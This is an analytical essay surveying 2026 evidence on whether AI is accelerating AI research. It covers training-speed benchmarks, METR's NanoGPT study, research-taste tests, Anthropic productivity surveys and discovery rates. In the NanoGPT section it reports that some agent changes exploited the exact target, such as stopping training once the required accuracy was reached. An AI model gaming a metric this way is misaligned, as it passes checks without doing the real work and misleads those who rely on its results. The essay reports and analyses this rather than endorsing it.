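Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs the training-speed test that Clark cites. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview 11 months later. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup.

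An increase in speedup from 3 to 52 is 4.1 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. METR's software time horizon has doubled at a similar rate since 2024, once every 2.9 months, but the similarity means little because doubling a speedup is not the same as doubling the length of task that an AI can do.

Converting the speedups into human working time requires knowing how long a person takes to reach a 52-fold speedup. Anthropic gives only the time for a fourfold speedup, which is two doublings. The table shows extrapolations from that time under two assumptions.

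| If, for a person, | 3-fold takes | 52-fold takes | Human time matched by AI doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|
| every doubling of speed takes equally long | 3 to 6 hours | 11 to 23 hours | 6 months |
| each doubling takes twice as long as the one before | 3 to 5 hours | 68 to 136 hours | 2.4 months |

The same two scores could therefore mean that AI's progress on this task was slower than METR's software trend or faster.

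The size of the speedup also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. If the original program takes 520 seconds and the final one takes 10, the speedup is 52-fold. If an engineer had already cut the original to 130 seconds, the same final program would be only a 13-fold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speedup, and says the comparisons between models and with a person are more informative because all start from the same code. Those comparisons show that Claude went from slightly below what a researcher could do in half a day to far above it in under a year, but it would take results from more than two dates to show whether progress was speeding up.

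### The expenditure horizon

A tougher test starts from code that people have already worked hard to speed up. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips in as little time as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April count, METR (2026) credited AI agents with four of the recent records.

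METR used this contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only on smaller budgets. Unlike a time horizon, this measure includes the cost of running experiments, which is a large part of the cost of AI research.

METR first estimated the cost of human-made improvements. In interviews, two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8%. From this and an AI model's estimates for other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

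METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each model had five days and up to $10,000 to cover its own running costs and its experiments. When a model reported a faster version, METR reran that version more than 40 times, because training times vary from run to run.

The reported gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, were noise, and their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with an improvement of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work.

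The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but the acceptable ones accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as it reached the required accuracy. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best idea was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model found by measuring how long each part of the program took.

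METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on its progress. The study did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either people or agents alone.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 rather than $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks its agents wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most models' costs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have let them find larger speedups.

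Anthropic and METR both tested how much AI could speed up training code. The speedup was 52-fold in Anthropic's test and 1.5% in METR's. The tests used different models, but most of the gap probably comes from how much people had already optimized the starting code. AI is now very good at finding improvements that a skilled person would find in a day, but much worse at finding ones that dozens of people have missed. Further progress in AI depends more on finding those missed improvements, because experts have also spent years optimizing AI companies' own training code.

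### Choosing the next experiment

The reason to test judgement separately is that good judgement saves computing power. *TastyBench* explains that a model with good research taste picks the right experiment to run, so it learns more from less compute.

Anthropic tested Claude models' judgement using records of its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session off course before it recovered. It showed the models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better step. It chose the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

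Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, it would do better than the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

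Another weakness is that the judge had evidence that the human's step had led to a detour, but none on whether the AI's suggestion would have gone wrong too, because nobody had tried it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also points out that AI judges tend to favour answers like their own. The second set of moments shows that the judge did not simply prefer AI, but it could still have biased the results somewhat. Such bias would matter less for the comparison between models. Even there, with 129 moments, the rise of 13 points is only about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

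Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, released in October 2026, runs the experiments that models propose instead of relying on an AI judge. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. The model keeps proposing experiments in this way until it has used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours have passed. Human experts work under the same conditions with the same coding agent, but may not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each task, and their best attempt on each task is the standard for comparison.

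The main result is a "compute multiplier", the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

TasteVal is also one of the few research tests that show when progress accelerated. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and every 3 months after that. This acceleration came late enough for coding agents to have contributed to it, unlike the one in 2024.

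But the acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. The models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no change in December 2025. Both results can be correct because experiments usually bring large gains at first and small ones later. The table shows this for a hypothetical expert, compared with models that each use their full 40 hours.

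| Model's final score, relative to the expert's | Time the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 1/8 |
| 80% | 10 hours | 1/4 |
| 95% | 20 hours | 1/2 |
| 100% | 40 hours | 1 |

Each row doubles the multiplier but requires a smaller gain in the final score than the row before. If final scores double every 14.6 months, models take about ten months to go from 50% to 80%, less than four to reach 95% and about one more to reach 100%, so the multiplier accelerates sharply while the scores grow at a constant rate. The real calculation also compares models with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0, so this effect may not explain the whole change.

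The multiplier is arguably the more useful scale for forecasting, since a company cares how soon it gets a result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research taste alone can lead to runaway progress, the probability of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%. They call this naive because it assumes that TasteVal reflects research at the leading companies and that the recent trend will continue. They designed TasteVal's tasks to give quick, clear feedback, which much frontier research does not provide.

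### Judging proposals in advance

Researchers often have to choose between projects before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of choice with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores given with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

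The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preference on 60% of the pairs of proposals, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77%, using a score for each proposal drawn from a researcher in the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one such researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of judgement. It corresponds to about 55 correct answers out of 92, and a model guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one reached that score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

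Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so it cannot reliably rank the models and could miss a modest improvement between generations.

The test's conditions might also explain low scores. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used little text to reason and could not search the web. The researchers could also talk to each other, while the models worked alone. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

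TasteVal and TASTE do not necessarily contradict each other. On TasteVal, a model can run an experiment, see that it failed and try something else, and the final score depends on whether its choices worked. On TASTE, the model gets one chance and is scored against experts' opinions of the idea, and those opinions may be wrong. Models could therefore be good at learning from experiments but poor at predicting which projects are worth starting.

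*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses human opinion to test how well models judge ideas. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Its size should allow finer comparisons between models than TASTE's 92 pairs. But reviewers' scores are noisy. The NeurIPS conference has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

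### Whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites those NeurIPS results as a reason not to rely on peer review of AI-written papers. One of three AI-written papers had already scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central research questions of two papers that had not yet been published, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed its work. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

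The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as findings and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so AI was better at recognising a bad research design than at replacing it with a good one.

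Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Some evidence suggests that later models still have trouble with this kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

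AI has done much better on an open-ended problem with a numerical score. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

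A high score of this kind shows that AI can produce a better system, but a feedback loop also requires each new AI to be better than the last at making improvements. Chen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves or other AI. The clearest test is to give an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison. In the others, the later version might do better only because it starts from a better system.

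### One capability or several

AI research capabilities have improved unevenly. By 2026, models had saturated tests of reproduction and bug repair, and one had outperformed human experts at choosing experiments with quick feedback. But that year, models could barely tell strong research proposals from weak ones, and they failed at two projects where nobody had defined success in advance.

A model can also lead in one part of AI research and lag in another. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall score on GDPx, which includes tasks in recursive self-improvement, but was bad at software engineering. Whether research-relevant capabilities are ahead of those in another domain therefore depends on which ones are measured. Coding could be well ahead of law, for example, while judging proposals might show no lead.

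The parts of research that people still have to do also limit how much automating the other parts can speed it up. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this kind of bottleneck ends a "growth spurt". Anthropic thinks progress could accelerate even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. But it has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

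Tests of research work give little support to the idea that research abilities sped up first. Most report only a starting score and a recent one, which are not enough to detect a change of pace. WeirdML, the machine-learning coding test in Epoch AI's study, has a longer record but no clear break in its trend. TasteVal has a break on one of its two scales, but 20 months after the best estimate for the break in Epoch AI's general index. If the TasteVal break is real, the ability to choose experiments sped up after AI capabilities in general did. That speedup could still be an early effect of AI's help with research, but showing this would require a test of law or computer use that covers the same months and has no matching break.

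## Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence from inside AI companies

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, seemed to show coding pulling ahead of other abilities. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares the model's position on two versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On Anthropic's version, the model represented about six months of progress in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6. On Epoch AI's version, outside estimates put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step work, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics for the strongest models. If so, the jump was in research-relevant abilities rather than general ones.

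### Two readings of the same scores

A reader's comment under Todd's article undermined the comparison. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Mythos Preview. The outside estimate came from Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's own figures to Epoch's scale to compare Claude with OpenAI's and Google's models. Both results therefore came from the same tests, so they cannot show that scores jumped on coding-heavy tests but not on general ones.

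The readings differed because one compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models and the other compared it with the whole industry. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year, and a company that has kept pace 5 points behind catches up in two months. The company gains 7.5 points in that time, while the industry gains 2.5. The company's progress is three times faster than before, but its new model is exactly on the industry's trend. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI. Companies often overtake one another. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the record has changed hands between companies 12 times since GPT-4.

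Extra weight on coding would not necessarily produce a jump either. Epoch AI found that Claude models were relatively strong in software in most generations, so a coding-heavy index favours older Claude models as well as new ones, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

The table compares later ECI scores with the trend Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June. Its last column extends that trend back from mid-November at 14 points a year.

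| Model | Released | ECI | Trend at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 161, converted from Anthropic's scores | 159 to 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | About 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

Todd says the estimate of 161 is probably slightly too high because Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jump in Anthropic's index therefore made little difference to the industry's trend. Scores did not rise clearly above that trend until the autumn, with Fable 5.2.

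METR's time horizon is a more direct test of research-relevant abilities. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success. Anthropic reports that METR estimated "at least" 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, two months of ordinary progress would raise that to 17 hours, and six months' worth would raise it to 34. METR's estimate can't show which is closer for Mythos Preview, because 16 hours is near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The clearest jump was in cybersecurity, which does little to advance AI research.

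### How much AI was helping

A feedback loop could have produced six months of progress in two only if AI had tripled the pace of Anthropic's research. The company's staff reported large gains. According to Todd, the median researcher said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. In March, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

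Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that software developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, citing its sample size and question framing. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's own survey of technical workers, in which respondents reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

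Anthropic's figures for code are larger still. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

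Even if all the extra code were equally useful, engineers' work as a whole would speed up less than eightfold, because writing code is only part of it. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% of the time it used to, a speedup of less than 1.8-fold.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but a rise from 0.1% to 10% would affect research very differently from a rise from 0.01% to 1%. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI companies probably still spend much less on running AI for research than on staff and experiments. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI finds coding agents useful, but it measures how much compute they use, not how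 much they contribute to research.

Anthropic's measurements of automation are more useful for working out when AI could have had an effect. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had a Claude model rate how much of each one Claude did. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request and a person approved the result. The model's ratings exactly matched staff members' ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members agreed with each other 35% of the time. AI assisted with much of Anthropic's research before Mythos Preview but led a substantial share only afterwards.

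### From faster work to faster progress

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster work does not speed up progress by the same factor. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the relationship is a simple power law, those two numbers give:

speed-up in progress = (gain in labour productivity)^0.39

By this formula, tripling the pace of progress would take a 17-fold gain in labour productivity. The self-reported fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. That gain also came from using Mythos Preview itself, which could have contributed little to its own development. The doubling that staff reported for Opus 4.6 would make progress 1.3 times as fast, so two months of work would yield about 2.6 months of progress. The feedback loop was therefore too weak to explain the apparent jump.

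Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the labour productivity gain the company had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, guesses it would take about a fivefold gain.

Cotra (2026) reaches an intermediate figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour productivity must rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain must be larger, perhaps tenfold.

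The next table applies a power law to each estimate. Todd's sixfold figure is implied by his numbers for a 1.6-fold gain.

| Source | Labour gain needed to double progress | Speed-up from a 4-fold labour gain | Speed-up from a 12-fold labour gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Todd | 6-fold | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Cotra | 10-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 40-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 |

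On every estimate, a fourfold gain falls well short of tripling the pace of progress. But Cotra says that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. If they were right, AI was already speeding up progress considerably, even on Anthropic's sceptical assumption.

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the feedback loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI went from giving no help to quadrupling research effort over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% per point, research effort would have increased more than ninefold.

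The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole, since people overestimate their gains and labour is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, but the newer self-reports do not clearly show this, since a rise from 4-fold to 12-fold while scores went from about 161 to 174 also works out at 9% a point. This comparison assumes that the two sets of self-reports are equally reliable and that the internal models were no better than Fable 5.2. If the internal models were better, the return was lower.

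### What else could explain the jump

Todd thought Mythos Preview most likely reflected chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large.

A larger training run could easily have produced six months of progress in two months. That much progress is about 5 ECI points more than the usual trend would give. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each natural log unit of training compute, so the extra 5 points would take a little over twice the expected compute. Five times the expected compute would add more than 10 points. The model's price is only indirect evidence of its size, and even weaker evidence of how much compute Anthropic used to train it.

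Todd also considered whether AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors. A model that could use these skills to complete a weeks-long task might soon manage a months-long one, and scores on long tasks would then rise faster and faster even if AI did no research. One commenter objected that a junior programmer who can finish a weeks-long task cannot necessarily direct a large project for years.

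Each of these explanations predicts a different result for later models. If the result was due to chance, it should disappear. If the company was catching up, it should return to the industry's pace once it has caught up. If the jump came from a large training run, scores should stay higher but not rise faster afterwards. Testing these predictions required scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

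### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR gained access to those scores between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

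METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since. Globaia reports that METR estimated the ratio between these rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its broader judgement, METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

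The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica reports that alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR says 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the leading companies in 2025, because part of its later progress was catching up. Catching up would then account for more than half of the apparent acceleration. But METR also says 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, because that would have inflated their old scores.

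It is harder to check how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine most of the reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers speed up.

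Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They say this puts the real speed-up five months ahead of the one in their *AI 2027* scenario. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). A 1.7-fold speed-up is also plausible given the 12-fold gain that staff reported, since the table's estimates for such a gain range from 1.6 to 2.9. That range is so wide that the agreement is only moderately reassuring.

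In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models from mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

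### A jump, a steeper trend or a late arrival

The unreleased models make it unlikely that chance explains everything since April. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after it, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

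The data could still reflect both a jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. We would expect this pattern if a large training run caused the jump and AI's help with research then sped up progress. It also fits METR's view of training compute, since one unusually large run can raise a score without making compute grow faster over the whole year.

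The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration might be a delayed version of the one that reasoning models brought to OpenAI a year earlier, as a LessWrong writer argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. Each company therefore accelerated once, and the industry's leading scores did not speed up twice. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, so it is not obvious that they caused Anthropic's.

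This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than AI assistance does, because the pace changed around October 2025, five months before Claude led even 1% of the company's research work. METR thinks other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. The benefit of a new training method should eventually fade, while Claude's share of the work has grown quickly.

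Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if AI did not add much research labour, progress must have sped up because the same amount of research started producing larger improvements, perhaps due to reinforcement learning. This would make a future feedback loop stronger, since any labour AI added later would achieve more, but it would not mean AI was already speeding up its own development.

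OpenAI is a useful comparison because it adopted reasoning models early and has recently increased its internal use of coding agents. If those agents greatly speed up research, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time, but there is no reason to expect this if Anthropic's acceleration came only from adopting reasoning training late. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, Anthropic gets a larger engineering speed-up from AI than OpenAI does, and OpenAI gets a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. A second acceleration at OpenAI might therefore be smaller or come later than Anthropic's.

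None of this establishes that research-relevant abilities sped up first. METR estimated the overall pace on well-specified tasks and did not compare coding with law or computer use. Anthropic's acceleration also appears in the ordinary ECI, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, so it does not depend on Anthropic's choice of internal tests. Claude's old weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.6, so during the first months of the acceleration Claude was also catching up in mathematics, not just pulling ahead in code. This weakens the case for an acceleration in coding alone, but not for one in easily checked work generally, since mathematics is also easy to check.

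## The pace of new discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Outsiders cannot inspect most of what happens inside AI companies, but they can count the public discoveries people make with AI's help. Benchmarks saturate, but there are still software flaws to find and theorems to prove. Discoveries also provide results that people wanted and did not already have, whereas benchmark designers usually know the answers in advance. However, the number of discoveries depends on more than AI's ability. It also rises when more people search or spend more on searching, and falls once they have found the easy ones.

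METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, compiles about twenty such records. METR looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It chose that date because AI's effects might have become visible by then, and did not estimate it from the data. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so the totals include work by people using AI as well as by AI alone. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain after its audit.

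METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated somewhat, and that the discovery of more efficient algorithms showed no clear change in pace. Someone who expects research-relevant capabilities to accelerate first would have predicted almost the opposite, because a feedback loop requires AI research to produce better algorithms.

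### Software vulnerabilities

Publicly disclosed security flaws usually receive a standard identifier called a CVE, which makes them easy to count. The last column of the table assumes that each count kept growing at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
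| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The rise continued in the autumn. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the technology site Clubic, the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total. If both figures refer to the same database, the rate of new entries roughly doubled after early August. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year.

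It is unclear how much of this surge is due to AI. METR found signs of AI involvement in 15 of cURL's 36 reports, but in 14 of those the only sign was that the finder worked for an AI security company. The share of reports with signs of AI involvement was 11% for Firefox and 1.3% for Microsoft. Even without those 15 reports, cURL's count was growing almost five times as fast as in 2025, so either many finders did not mention using AI or people were also searching harder. VulnCheck, a security firm, credits AI with most of the overall surge, according to Clubic.

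Counts of reports probably overstate the growth in useful discovery. A flaw that can crash a rarely used feature counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over a computer, and METR found that the more serious categories had generally grown more slowly. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But cURL's maintainers rated 14 flaws above the lowest level in the first half of 2026, up from two in all of 2025, so minor flaws account for only part of the rise there.

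Another check is how many flaws attackers exploit. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so part of that gap may close. Clubic reported that the exploited share had stayed near 1.4% as of mid-November, which would mean exploited flaws had by then grown about as fast as reported ones.

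The dates are also imprecise, because Microsoft publishes its CVEs in monthly batches when it fixes the flaws, not when someone finds them. Much of the increase may come from searching old code thoroughly for the first time. If so, the rate could fall once AI has gone through that code, even while AI keeps getting better at finding flaws.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the field's main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. But AI makes it easier to write papers of any quality, so METR does not treat the number of papers as a measure of discovery.

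Lists of open problems drawn up in advance are a better guide because nobody can pad them. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 problems since 2018, and mathematicians resolved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, they resolved two more and half of another. AI contributed to the partial result and to one of the other two. Counting the partial result, that makes three in eight months. At the old rate, three or more would happen about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of acceleration.

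The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise, but METR had to use the publication years of papers to guess when people solved each problem. The resulting series also speeds up in 2024, before AI was solving many such problems, and METR has no good explanation for that.

OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and larger results followed in the autumn. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

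Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

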